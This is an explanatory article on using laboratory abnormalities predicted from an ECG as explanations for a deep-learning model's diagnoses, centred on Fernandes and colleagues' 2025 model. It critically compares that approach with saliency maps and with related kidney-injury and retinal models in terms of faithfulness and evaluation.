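# Explaining Clinical Deep-Learning Diagnoses by Predicting Laboratory Abnormalities and Other Clinical Findings from the Same Signal

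## What does it mean to explain a diagnosis by predicting something else?

Deep-learning models can diagnose disease from medical signals such as heart tracings and X-rays, but they compute each diagnosis using a very large set of learned numbers that clinicians cannot interpret. Some researchers have therefore built models that predict other clinical findings from the same signal and report them with the diagnosis. They offer these findings as an indirect explanation. The user sees them as reasons for the diagnosis, although the model does not compute the diagnosis from them.

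Fernandes, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Clinical Knowledge into ECGs Representation*, built such a model for the electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose a woman arrives in an emergency department short of breath. A nurse records an ECG, and the model returns "heart failure" and "high creatinine". Laboratories measure creatinine in blood, but nobody has drawn any of hers. The patient is invented, but the high creatinine example comes from the paper, which suggests telling the clinician that the model predicts a diagnosis and "it's doing so as it also is predicting" the abnormal blood result.

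### One signal, two outputs

To record a 12-lead ECG, staff place ten electrodes on the chest and limbs and measure voltages over time, as *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021) explains. The machine combines these voltages into twelve traces, called leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves: a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a tall spike called the QRS complex as the main pumping chambers activate, and a rounded T wave as those chambers recover. Cardiologists work from the rate, the rhythm, the heights of the waves and the times between them. They also judge shapes, such as whether the ST segment, the flat stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, sits above or below the baseline. A typical recording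 lasts ten seconds, which at 500 measurements a second gives 60,000 numbers across the twelve leads.

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood, so a high level usually means that the kidneys are working poorly. Laboratories report each result beside a reference range, which by convention covers the middle 95 per cent of results from healthy people. The upper limit for creatinine in adults is about 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, though it varies with sex and between laboratories. A laboratory abnormality is a yes-or-no label for a result above or below the range, such as "Hemoglobin_high" or "Urea Nitrogen_low" in the model of Fernandes and colleagues. The label doesn't record how far the result is from the range, so creatinine levels of 1.4 and 8 both count as high, although a patient at 8 may need dialysis and one at 1.4 may need no treatment.

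An electrocardiogram (ECG) could plausibly show signs of kidney trouble. Failing kidneys clear less potassium, and high potassium alters how the heart conducts electrical signals and recovers after each beat, as Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026) note in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of what such models can detect.

An encoder E turns the raw signal x into a much shorter list of numbers, the embedding h = E(x). Small networks called heads then turn the embedding into scores. One head produces a score for each diagnosis, D(h), and another produces a score for each laboratory abnormality, L(h). Neither head uses the other's output, so deleting the laboratory head from the finished model would not change the diagnosis. But it would not change the embedding either, including any information about creatinine it contains.

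### Scoring a prediction

Most papers in this field grade such outputs by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For example, a model might give scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients with high creatinine, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three patients without it. There are six ways to pair a positive patient with a negative one. The patient at 0.8 scores higher than all three negatives, and the patient at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is about 0.83.

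AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83. For the same reason, it does not depend on the threshold at which a model raises an alarm. A model with a high AUROC can therefore still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, tested a model designed to detect heartbeats with a risk of a dangerous rhythm in people with epilepsy. The model reached an AUROC of 0.903, but at its default threshold it identified 85 of the 125 at-risk beats and also flagged 983 harmless ones, because only about 1.5 per cent of the beats were at risk.

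### Why not a saliency map?

The usual way to explain an ECG model is with a saliency map, also called a heat map or attribution map. It scores every point of the signal for its influence on the output and colours the tracing by score. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if the signal changed slightly at a point, while others blank out a stretch of signal and run the model again.

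Such a map can be informative. Hicks and colleagues trained a network to tell a person's sex from an ECG, which cardiologists find nearly impossible, and it was right 89 per cent of the time. Their maps were brightest over the QRS complex, especially the downslope of its main peak. Blanking the QRS complex cut accuracy to 62 per cent, while blanking the P wave had little effect, so the maps had highlighted a region the network relied on. But they did not show which features of that region the network used. A simple statistical model given the measurements the researchers could name (the width of the complex and the heights and timings of its peaks) was right 73 per cent of the time.

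The same gap between location and finding appears in *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms*, where saliency was highest in the P wave and the short segment after it. A cardiologist would want to know whether the wave was broad, notched or early, but the map's colours don't show this. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) attribute this limit to the form of the map. It assigns a number to each sample separately, so it cannot represent a relation between samples, such as the length of an interval or the slope of a segment.

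Fernandes and colleagues gave two reasons to look for an alternative to saliency maps, this mismatch with clinical vocabulary and the maps' lack of robustness. Measurements published since then support the second reason for ECGs. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared twelve saliency methods on models trained on more than 870,000 recordings. They trained each model ten times from different random starting values and found that for most methods the maps from those copies correlated only moderately, at 0.41 to 0.65 on average. Some of that disagreement could reflect real differences between the copies, since two networks may reach the same accuracy in different ways. It is harder to excuse that, with three of the methods, the maps still partly resembled the originals after the researchers had replaced everything the network had learned with random numbers.

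Gumpfer and colleagues found a similar problem with ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that doctors recognise mainly from the ST segment. For the same model and recordings, one explanation method assigned 4.6 per cent of its relevance to that segment, while a variant of the method assigned 63.8 per cent.

Heat maps have not helped doctors much either. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed two physicians heat maps from another sex-prediction model. The physicians could not match the bright areas to any consistent feature of the tracing, and they trusted the model less afterwards. Two physicians are a very small sample, though, and the model was right only 74 per cent of the time. A broader review, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*,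 reports that clinicians find the maps "somewhat helpful" as reassurance but rarely change a patient's care because of them. Researchers still use heat maps, for example in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*.

By comparison, "high creatinine" is an appealing explanation because it is a named finding, clinicians already know what it implies, and a blood test can check it within hours.

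### Three claims under one word

The meaning of the pair "heart failure, high creatinine" is less obvious. It could mean that the embedding contains information about creatinine, or that the heart-failure score depends on that information and would change if the information did. It could also mean that the woman in the emergency department has raised creatinine and that this is part of what is wrong with her.

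The paper by Fernandes and colleagues contains phrases that support each reading. It says that the embedding "contains physiologically relevant information", that the system can "explain its diagnostic reasoning", and that the clinician gains insight into "potential physiological drivers". A smaller version of the model shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose the embedding is just two numbers, a and b. The creatinine head uses only a, and its score rises with a. Across thousands of patients, a tends to be larger in those whose blood tests show high creatinine, so the embedding contains the information. But the diagnosis head uses only b, so changing a would not change the heart-failure score. The clinician would see the same screen whether the woman's blood test then came back at a normal 0.9 or at 2.4, with failing kidneys adding to her breathlessness.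 The message would be true of her only in the second case, and in neither case would it describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

Next, let the diagnosis head give a heavy weight to a, as it might learn to do if heart failure and kidney disease often occurred together in the training records. Suppose the woman's kidneys are healthy, but a drug she takes has altered her ECG in a way that makes a large. Her heart-failure score rises because of a creatinine problem that she does not have. The diagnosis depends on the information, and the clinical claim is false. (The independence has one limit here. A head cannot use what the embedding lacks, so wherever the diagnosis depends on creatinine information, the embedding must contain it.)

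In practice, some models have relied on things that were not part of the illness. Hicks and colleagues describe chest X-ray networks that distinguished lung cancer from pneumonia using labels in the image that revealed the referring department. The networks failed on X-rays without such labels.

The clinical claim can also be true by itself. The woman may be breathless because her kidneys have failed and no longer remove fluid, even if her ECG shows no trace of this. Shaulian and colleagues point out that the familiar ECG changes may be absent even when potassium is dangerously high. If a carried no information about creatinine in anyone, the creatinine head would have no basis for telling patients with high creatinine from others. It might still output "high creatinine" for this patient and be right by luck.

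Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To learn whether the embedding contains the information, researchers can compare the creatinine scores with blood tests from patients who were not in the training data, and AUROC is a natural measure for that. To learn whether the diagnosis depends on the creatinine information, they can change that information and see whether the diagnosis changes. Concept bottleneck models build in this dependence by computing the diagnosis from the named findings, while concept activation vectors test a trained model for sensitivity to a finding. To learn whether abnormal creatinine explains a patient's symptoms, someone has to draw blood and then judge whether the result accounts for them. Shaulian and colleagues similarly treat any positive output of an ECG model as a risk signal to confirm.

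### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms faithfulness and plausibility describe part of this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about models that process language, but the definitions also apply to other models. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, use the same idea of faithfulness for ECG models.

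High creatinine is a plausible explanation for a diagnosis of heart failure, because doctors know that a weak heart reduces blood flow to the kidneys and that weak kidneys overload the heart. The explanation is plausible in every version of the two-number model, but it is faithful only in the version where the diagnosis head reads a. For the X-ray networks, an explanation that cited the department label would have been faithful but wholly implausible, and far more useful to a hospital than a convincing story about lung tissue.

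Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it believing that it describes the model. They also warn against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Better decisions by users also do not prove that an explanation reflects how a system reached its answer. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the system's reasoning.

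Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. Hutchinson and colleagues alter the part of the ECG that a saliency map marks as important and measure how far the predicted risk falls. The equivalent for the woman with heart failure would be to remove the creatinine information from her embedding and run the diagnosis head again. The result would be a matter of degree, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should treat faithfulness in general. If her heart-failure score fell from 0.82 to 0.80, "high creatinine" would faithfully explain very little of that score.

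## How does an ECG model explain its diagnoses with predicted laboratory abnormalities?

Fernandes and colleagues presented their model in 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. ECG models diagnose more accurately when they also receive blood results, vital signs and other information about the patient, but they then need this information for every new patient. Besides explaining diagnoses, the researchers wanted a model that would learn from this information during training and afterwards need only the ECG. Such a model would suit the woman in the emergency department, whose blood nobody has drawn.

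They used MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection of recordings from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, linked to the patients' hospital records. They followed the data split and encoder design of an existing benchmark for emergency care. Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff (2024) introduced that benchmark in *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms*, using 129,057 ECGs from 71,098 patients, each recorded within 90 minutes of arrival. Each ECG is paired with a table of up to 470 entries about the patient, such as age, weight, blood pressure and blood results, with summaries of how repeated measurements changed. There are also 1,428 yes-or-no diagnosis labels.

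The labels come from the codes the hospital assigned at discharge. Hospitals use these codes mainly for billing, and Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues warn that they are biased and incomplete. A "heart failure" label in this dataset means that the hospital coded heart failure for that stay.

### Matching ECGs to patient records

The first stage of training uses no diagnoses. The signal encoder, a type of network called S4, turns the ECG into an embedding. It processes the recording in sequence and updates an internal state as it goes, so early parts can influence how it processes later ones. A simpler network turns the patient's table into a second embedding. Two more networks, called projectors, convert the embeddings into lists of equal length, zₓ for the ECG and zₘ for the table. Training adjusts the networks until the two lists from the same patient are similar.

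The Barlow Twins loss measures the resemblance. A loss is a number that training is designed to reduce. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues developed this one for images in *Barlow Twins* (2021). They made two distorted copies of each picture, for example by cropping and blurring it, and passed both through the same network. Fernandes and colleagues replace the two copies with the ECG and the table, and use a separate network for each.

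The loss depends on a grid of correlations. For a batch of patients, Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the i-th number in zₓ and the j-th number in zₘ, and lies between −1 and 1. The loss is

loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum, the invariance term, shrinks as numbers in the same position become more strongly correlated. If the first number in zₓ rises with the patient's heart rate, training pushes the first number in zₘ to do the same. But the networks could minimize this term by encoding heart rate in every position, and so learn only one fact. The second sum, the redundancy reduction term, prevents this because it grows when numbers in different positions correlate. The constant λ sets its weight.

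For example, when each list has two numbers and λ is 1, correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 between matching positions and 0.1 and 0.2 between the others give a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.18. If all the numbers followed heart rate, every correlation might be 0.9. The first term would then fall from 0.13 to 0.02, but the second would rise from 0.05 to 1.62.

Zbontar and colleagues tested each term's contribution by training image networks without it. With both terms, a simple classifier trained on the resulting embeddings classified 71.4 per cent of pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent with only the invariance term and to 0.1 per cent with only the redundancy term, the same as guessing among a thousand categories. They set λ to just 0.005, but their lists had 8,192 numbers, so the second sum had 8,191 correlations for every one in the first. Fernandes and colleagues do not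 report their λ or list length.

This loss preserves different information for patients than for pictures. Two copies of a picture differ only in their distortions, so whatever they share describes the picture. An ECG and a patient's table share less. Both contain heart rate, and networks can estimate age from an ECG, but a subtle change in the shape of one wave may correspond to nothing in the table. The loss then does not train the encoder to keep that change, though later training on diagnoses can bring it back. Fernandes and colleagues write that the first stage makes the embedding "highly predictive" of the clinical data, but they do not report the correlations it reached or test what can be recovered from the embedding after that stage.

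It is also unclear whether the table includes blood results at this stage. The abstract lists the sources of clinical knowledge as "laboratory exams, vitals, biometrics", but the description of the method lists only demographics, vital signs and biometrics. The overview of data requirements does not settle the matter, because the third stage needs laboratory results as labels whether or not the table includes them. The paper calls that stage a "reconstruction" task, which would fit if the encoder had already learned from the results, but elsewhere it uses the term "pseudo-reconstruction".

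If the table included creatinine, the first stage trained the encoder directly to find traces of it in the ECG, and these traces might partly explain the improved diagnoses. If the table left creatinine out, any benefit from this stage came from facts like age and blood pressure, and the encoder could have picked up creatinine only through its links with them. In both cases, the test is fair in one respect, because the model receives only the ECGs of patients it has not trained on.

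### Adding the two heads

In the second stage, the researchers attach a diagnosis head to the signal encoder and train it on the discharge codes. The head outputs a probability for each diagnosis, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/K) Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here K is the number of diagnoses, yₖ is 1 if the patient has diagnosis k and 0 if not, and pₖ is the predicted probability of diagnosis k. If a patient has heart failure, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

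This stage changes the encoder as well as the head, so it can overwrite what the encoder learned from the patient records. This is called catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, Fernandes and colleagues froze the encoder's early layers, keeping the learned numbers in those layers fixed while the later layers adapted. They do not specify how many layers they froze. For future versions, they suggest stronger protection, such as training the encoder to match the embeddings of a larger model with access to all the data.

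The third stage adds the laboratory head, which has the same form and loss as the diagnosis head but uses laboratory abnormalities as labels. Fernandes and colleagues do not state how many abnormalities it covers. The laboratory model in *CardioLab* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2024), which they use as a baseline, covers 137. They also considered training for all three goals at once, but found that combining the three losses made training unstable.

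Once training ends, the patient's table is no longer necessary, and both heads work from the ECG alone.

### What the scores show

Fernandes and colleagues evaluate both outputs by macro-averaged AUROC, the unweighted mean of the AUROCs for individual diagnoses or abnormalities, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. In the table below, "routine data" means vital signs, biometrics and similar information that doesn't require a blood test.

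| Model | Data for training, besides ECGs | Data at use, besides the ECG | Diagnoses | Laboratory abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-only baseline | Diagnoses | None | 0.768 | – |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Routine data, laboratory results, diagnoses | None | 0.795 | 0.701 |
| Baseline with all data | Routine data, laboratory results, diagnoses | Routine data, laboratory results | 0.826 | – |
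| Laboratory baseline | Routine data, laboratory results | Routine data | – | 0.762 |

Using all the clinical data at inference improves diagnostic performance by 0.058 over the ECG alone. The new model achieves about 47 per cent of that improvement (0.027) without needing any of those data at inference.

This result has no reported confidence interval, but the benchmark's intervals are a rough guide. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues reported 95 per cent intervals of 0.764 to 0.772 for their signal-only model and 0.822 to 0.829 for their model with all data. A score of 0.795 lies well outside both, so the gain is probably not due to chance in the choice of test patients.

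The cause of the gain is less certain. The new paper's results for the two diagnosis baselines match the benchmark's published figures to three decimals, which suggests that Fernandes and colleagues copied them and did not retrain those models. If so, other differences in training could have contributed to the gain. Training the same encoder on the same diagnoses with and without the first stage would be a cleaner test, but the paper does not include one. Fernandes and colleagues are fairly careful in their wording, writing that the results "suggest" that the approach works.

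The average also doesn't show which diagnoses improved. If it covers all 1,428, a rise of 0.027 could mean a small improvement in every diagnosis, or an improvement of 0.108 in a quarter of them and none in the rest. In the benchmark's own model with all data, the average for a group of diagnoses ranged from 0.74 for diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue to 0.88 for diseases of the circulation. Fernandes and colleagues give no results for individual diagnoses, so a cardiologist cannot tell whether the model has improved at recognising heart failure.

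They describe the laboratory result, 0.701 against 0.762, as "similar performance", which is generous. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, their model ranks the two wrongly about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent for the baseline. The shortfall of 0.061 is more than twice the gain of 0.027 that they count as an improvement in diagnosis. As they point out, the baseline has an advantage because it also receives routine data about the patient. But a user of the new model sees only that model's weaker predictions.

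The figure of 0.762 is itself hard to trace. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff worked with the whole of MIMIC-IV-ECG, including patients on the wards, and they printed scores only for the 23 abnormalities whose AUROC was above 0.7 with statistical confidence. Those 23 average 0.77. For all 137 to average 0.762, the other 114 would need an average of about 0.76, although none of them passed the test at 0.7. That would require a great many high but very uncertain scores. Perhaps Fernandes and colleagues retrained this baseline on emergency patients, or averaged over fewer abnormalities. The number also happens to be the printed score for low haemoglobin alone, which may be a coincidence. Until someone clarifies its origin, the comparison is a loose one. (How well an ECG predicts each laboratory test is a separate question, and the answer varies widely between tests.)

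### One embedding or two?

The explanation depends on predicting the diagnosis and the laboratory abnormality from the same embedding. Fernandes and colleagues state that their model does this, and their diagram shows a single encoder with two heads. Their description of training makes this harder to confirm, because if the encoder changes between stages, it produces different embeddings for the same ECG.

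The researchers write that they train "the signal encoder" itself to predict the abnormalities, which implies that the encoder changed again after the diagnosis stage. The laboratory head's score of 0.701 may therefore not describe the embedding behind the diagnoses. It would if the researchers had frozen the entire encoder after that stage and trained only the laboratory head, because both heads would then use the same embedding. The laboratory head would then be a probe, a classifier that tests what information an embedding contains.

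They may have taken the encoder from the diagnosis stage and continued to train it on laboratory abnormalities. The diagnosis head would then receive different embeddings from the ones it learned to use, which could lower its accuracy. If they measured the 0.795 before the laboratory training, that score would belong to an encoder that the finished model no longer has.

They may instead have copied the encoder after the first stage and trained one copy for diagnoses and the other for abnormalities. This would fit their description of the laboratory head as "independent" and attached to the "same pre-trained encoder". The copies would have identical frozen layers but different later ones.

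In the two-number model from earlier, the woman's ECG would then have two embeddings, say (0.2, 0.9) from the diagnosis copy and (0.8, 0.1) from the laboratory copy. The message "high creatinine" would come from the 0.8, which isn't used to calculate her heart-failure score. Both calculations would still use the frozen layers, but the whole recording passes through those layers, so two outputs can both depend on them and be otherwise unrelated.

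The question is still open, but anyone with the trained model could answer it quickly by comparing the embeddings that reach the two heads. Fernandes and colleagues do not link to any code, and they do not appear to have released any by October 2026. *Mejora del diagnóstico automatizado de electrocardiograma (ECG) mediante preentrenamiento multimodal*, by the same first author with Tuler and colleagues, does link to a public repository, but for a different model trained on ECGs and written reports.

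### From prediction to explanation

Fernandes and colleagues argue that predicted laboratory abnormalities fit clinical vocabulary better than heat maps do and require no extra data from the patient. They also consider these explanations more intuitive and "potentially more clinically useful". They plan to add clinical notes so that a future model could explain its predictions in sentences.

They then hypothesise that predicting abnormalities successfully gives a model a way to explain its diagnoses, and they use the laboratory AUROC as a proxy for explanation quality. The laboratory baseline scores higher, so by this measure it would, oddly, explain these diagnoses better than the model that made them, even though it is a separate model that makes no diagnoses.

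The proposed message also pairs each diagnosis with an "associated" abnormality, but the paper gives no rule for deciding which abnormality goes with which diagnosis. The laboratory head computes one set of scores per ECG, regardless of which diagnoses the other head produces. The benchmark's diagnoses range from heart failure and chronic kidney disease to multiple rib fractures. If a patient received all three diagnoses together with "high creatinine", the message could give high creatinine as the reason for each. High creatinine would not explain the rib fractures, and it would nearly repeat the kidney disease diagnosis, since doctors use creatinine to stage that disease.

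A simple first step would be to measure how the two outputs correlate, for example by checking whether patients with high predicted creatinine also tend to have high heart-failure scores, and whether this link is stronger or weaker than in their actual records. Fernandes and colleagues do not report this. They also did not compare the model with and without its laboratory head, so it is unknown whether adding the explanations affects the accuracy of the diagnoses.

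The paper acknowledges the most important of these limits, stating in bold that its evaluation "does not establish a causal relationship" between the predicted abnormalities and the diagnoses. It adds that the evaluation does not identify which abnormalities matter most to clinicians for a given diagnosis. The researchers suggest causal methods or studies with clinicians as next steps, but had carried out neither.

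Fernandes and colleagues make claims of different strength in the two abstracts on the NeurIPS website. In the one titled *Transfering Clinical Knowledge into ECGs Representation*, whose subtitle calls the diagnosis "interpretable", they promise "clinically relevant explanations". In the other, and in the preprint, they call the laboratory predictions "an indirect way to explain the model's output", which is closer to what they tested. Both abstracts still end by claiming to provide "physiologically grounded explanations", and neither mentions the limit that the paper prints in bold.

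Fernandes and colleagues posted the preprint on 7 December 2025 and had not revised it by late February 2026. They do not seem to have published a follow-up. Some of the same researchers had already tried another approach to interpretable diagnosis in *Clinically Interpretable Zero-Shot ECG Classification via Multimodal Learning and Expert-Aligned Descriptors* (de Souza, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), which combined ECGs with descriptions meant to match how experts characterise them.

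The Oldenburg group that built the baselines has continued to predict laboratory values, but without using them to explain diagnoses. In *ECG for laboratory values*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Strodthoff and Lopez Alcaraz, Palanchuk (2026) estimated NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, from ECGs and basic patient data. Palanchuk suggests that the estimate could complement the blood test but concludes that laboratory measurements remain necessary.

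## Where else have models reported predicted clinical findings beside a diagnosis or risk?

Other medical models had already reported predicted findings beside a diagnosis or risk when Fernandes and colleagues proposed using predicted laboratory abnormalities as explanations in 2025. The developers of those models usually had different reasons, such as improving training or giving doctors a forecast. The models also differ in how they compute the diagnosis or risk from the patient's data, which determines whether the predicted finding can influence it.

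The last column of this table supposes that someone overwrites the predicted finding in the finished model and leaves everything else alone.

| Design | How the model computes its outputs | Could the main output change? |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Separate heads compute the main output and the finding from one embedding | No |
| Two models | One network computes the main output, another the finding | No |
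| In sequence | One network predicts the finding, and another computes the main output from it | Yes |
| Added input | A network trained to predict the finding passes its embedding to the main predictor | No, although both depend on that embedding |
| Replacement | A network predicts the finding, and a fixed rule turns it into the main output | Yes |

### Why kidney injury is a special case

Most of the examples concern acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function over hours or days. Doctors diagnose it using criteria from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international guideline group. A patient meets them if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours or to at least 1.5 times its usual level within a week, or if urine output stays below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours. A man whose creatinine is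 normally 0.7 would qualify if it rose to 1.1 within a week, although many laboratories would report 1.1 as normal.

Creatinine is part of the definition of kidney injury, but not of heart failure or most other diagnoses that an ECG model makes. A predicted rise in creatinine is therefore certain to be relevant to a predicted kidney injury, but it may explain very little, because it nearly restates the prediction. A doctor would also want to know why creatinine will rise, for example because of a drug, an infection or low blood pressure.

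These models also take the patient's earlier creatinine results as input. They forecast a quantity the hospital already measures, while the ECG model has to infer creatinine from a heart recording.

### Side by side: DeepMind's kidney model

In 2019, DeepMind researchers published a model in *Nature* that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They developed it using the health records of 703,782 adults treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

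The network processes each record in six-hour blocks. It condenses the entries in each block into an embedding, which a recurrent part combines with the patient's history by carrying an internal state from block to block. From the result, the network predicts the risk of kidney injury over several future periods. It also predicts the highest value that each of seven blood tests relevant to kidney function will reach over the same periods. The tests are creatinine, urea nitrogen, sodium, potassium, chloride, calcium and phosphate. Training one network on several tasks at once is called multi-task learning.

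The model predicted 55.8 per cent of kidney injuries among inpatients, and 90.2 per cent of those that later required dialysis, at a setting that produced two false alerts for every true one. About half of the false alerts were for patients who had a kidney injury at some point in the same admission, so many of those errors were partly errors of timing. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, a review from 2021, lists the model's AUROC as 0.934 for the next 24 hours, 0.921 for 48 and 0.914 for 72. It cautions that this performance came from a large and heavily processed dataset.

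The DeepMind researchers also reported that the model correctly identified substantial future increases in the seven blood tests in 88.5 per cent of cases. The wording suggests that this is the model's sensitivity, the share of real increases it caught. If so, a model could score well while also predicting many increases that never happened. The figure also does not show how large the forecast errors were or whether the predicted risk depended on the forecasts.

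The researchers also reported that including the blood tests in training improved the prediction of kidney injury by around 3 per cent in most cases, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, recall is the share of injuries that the model detects, and the area summarises the trade-off between them across all thresholds. When outcomes are rare, false alarms can lower this area substantially while barely changing AUROC.

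Learning to forecast creatinine and the other tests during training improved the model's prediction of kidney injury by changing the shared part of the network. After training, though, deleting the blood-test outputs would not have changed the risk scores, as with the laboratory head of the ECG model. The comparison therefore supports training with auxiliary predictions, but it does not show that a patient's risk score was high because of her predicted creatinine.

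The DeepMind researchers offered the blood-test forecasts as further information for the doctor and did not claim that they explained the risk score. To explain a score, they listed the entries in the patient's record that had influenced it most. They studied this influence by occlusion, hiding entries and measuring how the prediction changed.

The two sets of outputs are separate, so they can disagree. The model could in principle give a patient a 70 per cent risk of kidney injury while forecasting that her creatinine will stay at 0.9. Unless it also predicted a fall in her urine output, those outputs would contradict each other, and the doctor would have reason to distrust at least one of them. A diagnosis of heart failure with normal predicted creatinine would not raise this suspicion, since many patients with heart failure have normal creatinine.

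The model is now mainly of historical interest. Members of the team published a general version of their method in *Use of deep learning to develop continuous-risk models for adverse event prediction* (Tomašev, Baur and colleagues, 2021). They used it to predict kidney injury, death, length of stay and readmission within 30 days, and released example code. Other researchers have since used concept activation vectors to examine kidney-injury models.

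*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) also tested how such models would behave on a ward. Researchers trained networks at one Korean hospital, tested them at another and on American data, and simulated a prediction every 12 hours. The network with the highest AUROC, 0.961, would have required staff to assess between 17.6 and 564 patients for each one who had a kidney injury. Another network, with an AUROC of 0.924, would have required only 1.5 to 2.4. The study gives a better account of the work that alerts create for staff, but the main output is still a risk of kidney injury.

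### Two models: the risk selects the creatinine forecast

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) also predicted kidney injury and creatinine, but used separate networks. In *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, they trained the networks on 69,081 patients at one Korean hospital and tested them on 72,352 at another. Each network receives up to seven days of data on 107 variables, including test results, vital signs and drugs. Model 1 predicts whether the patient will develop a kidney injury in the next seven days, and model 2 predicts creatinine after 24, 48 and 72 hours.

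The researchers trained separate versions of model 2 for patients model 1 predicts will develop an injury and for the rest. Model 1 therefore runs first, and its output determines which version forecasts creatinine. The forecast is not the reason for the risk, since deleting model 2 would leave the risk unchanged. A different risk, however, could change the forecast. If one new test result moved a patient across model 1's threshold, the forecast could jump simply because a different version produced it.

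Model 1 reached an AUROC of 0.88 at the first hospital and 0.84 at the second. Model 2's mean squared error ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 for higher-risk patients and from 0.03 to 0.08 for the others. If creatinine was measured in the usual milligrams per decilitre, the typical error for higher-risk patients was about 0.2 to 0.3 mg/dL. That is small for someone whose creatinine is rising towards 4, but close to the rise of 0.3 that can define a mild kidney injury.

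Kim and colleagues treated the creatinine forecast as a clinical output and explained the risk with other methods, including SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input variables. They also used model 2 to explore "what if" questions by changing an input, such as whether the patient was taking a drug that can harm the kidneys, and recording the effect on predicted future creatinine. Those experiments show how the model responds to its inputs, but they cannot establish whether stopping the drug would cause the same change in the patient.

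### In sequence: from a map of the retina to a referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that bases its diagnoses on predicted findings. Its input is a three-dimensional scan of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. One network labels each point of the scan as a type of tissue, fluid, sign of disease or imaging fault. A second network receives only this map of labels and uses it to compute the diagnoses and how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

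Two scans that produce the same map must therefore receive the same referral. Editing the map, for example by removing a pocket of fluid, could change the referral, although a small edit might not.

The researchers found direct evidence of this dependence when they tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. The mapping network had not been trained on such scans and mapped them poorly, and the system then gave the wrong referral for 46.6 per cent of 116 patients. When the researchers retrained the mapping network with examples from the new machine and left the referral network unchanged, the error rate fell to 3.4 per cent. Since only the maps had changed, the better maps must have caused the better referrals.

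De Fauw and colleagues intended the map to be both a working part of the system and something clinicians could inspect. It is a faithful explanation in one important respect, because it contains everything the referral network receives, but it is far more detailed than a short list of findings. An ophthalmologist who sees fluid on the map cannot be sure that the referral network relied on the fluid, because it could have used the thickness of a nearby layer or some pattern with no clinical name.

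### Added input: PathCare

*PathCare* (Sui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used predicted laboratory tests to improve predictions of readmission and death in hospital. Records with missed visits and missing tests are hard to learn from, and the researchers reasoned that a network trained to forecast a patient's next visit would have to learn how illnesses progress.

An auxiliary network turns the patient's past visits into an embedding u, and a further layer F turns u into forecasts of the next visit's test results, r = F(u). Training reduces the squared difference between these forecasts and the real results. Another network turns the same visits into a second embedding, v, for the main task. A gate, which is a set of learned weights that depend on the patient, suppresses the parts of u and v that seem unhelpful, and the model then computes the risk from both gated embeddings.

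The risk calculation uses u, not r. Suppose that u consists of two numbers and that F computes creatinine from the first alone. Altering F to double the creatinine forecast would not change the patient's predicted risk of death. Changing the first number in u could affect both outputs, unless the gate had suppressed that number for this patient.

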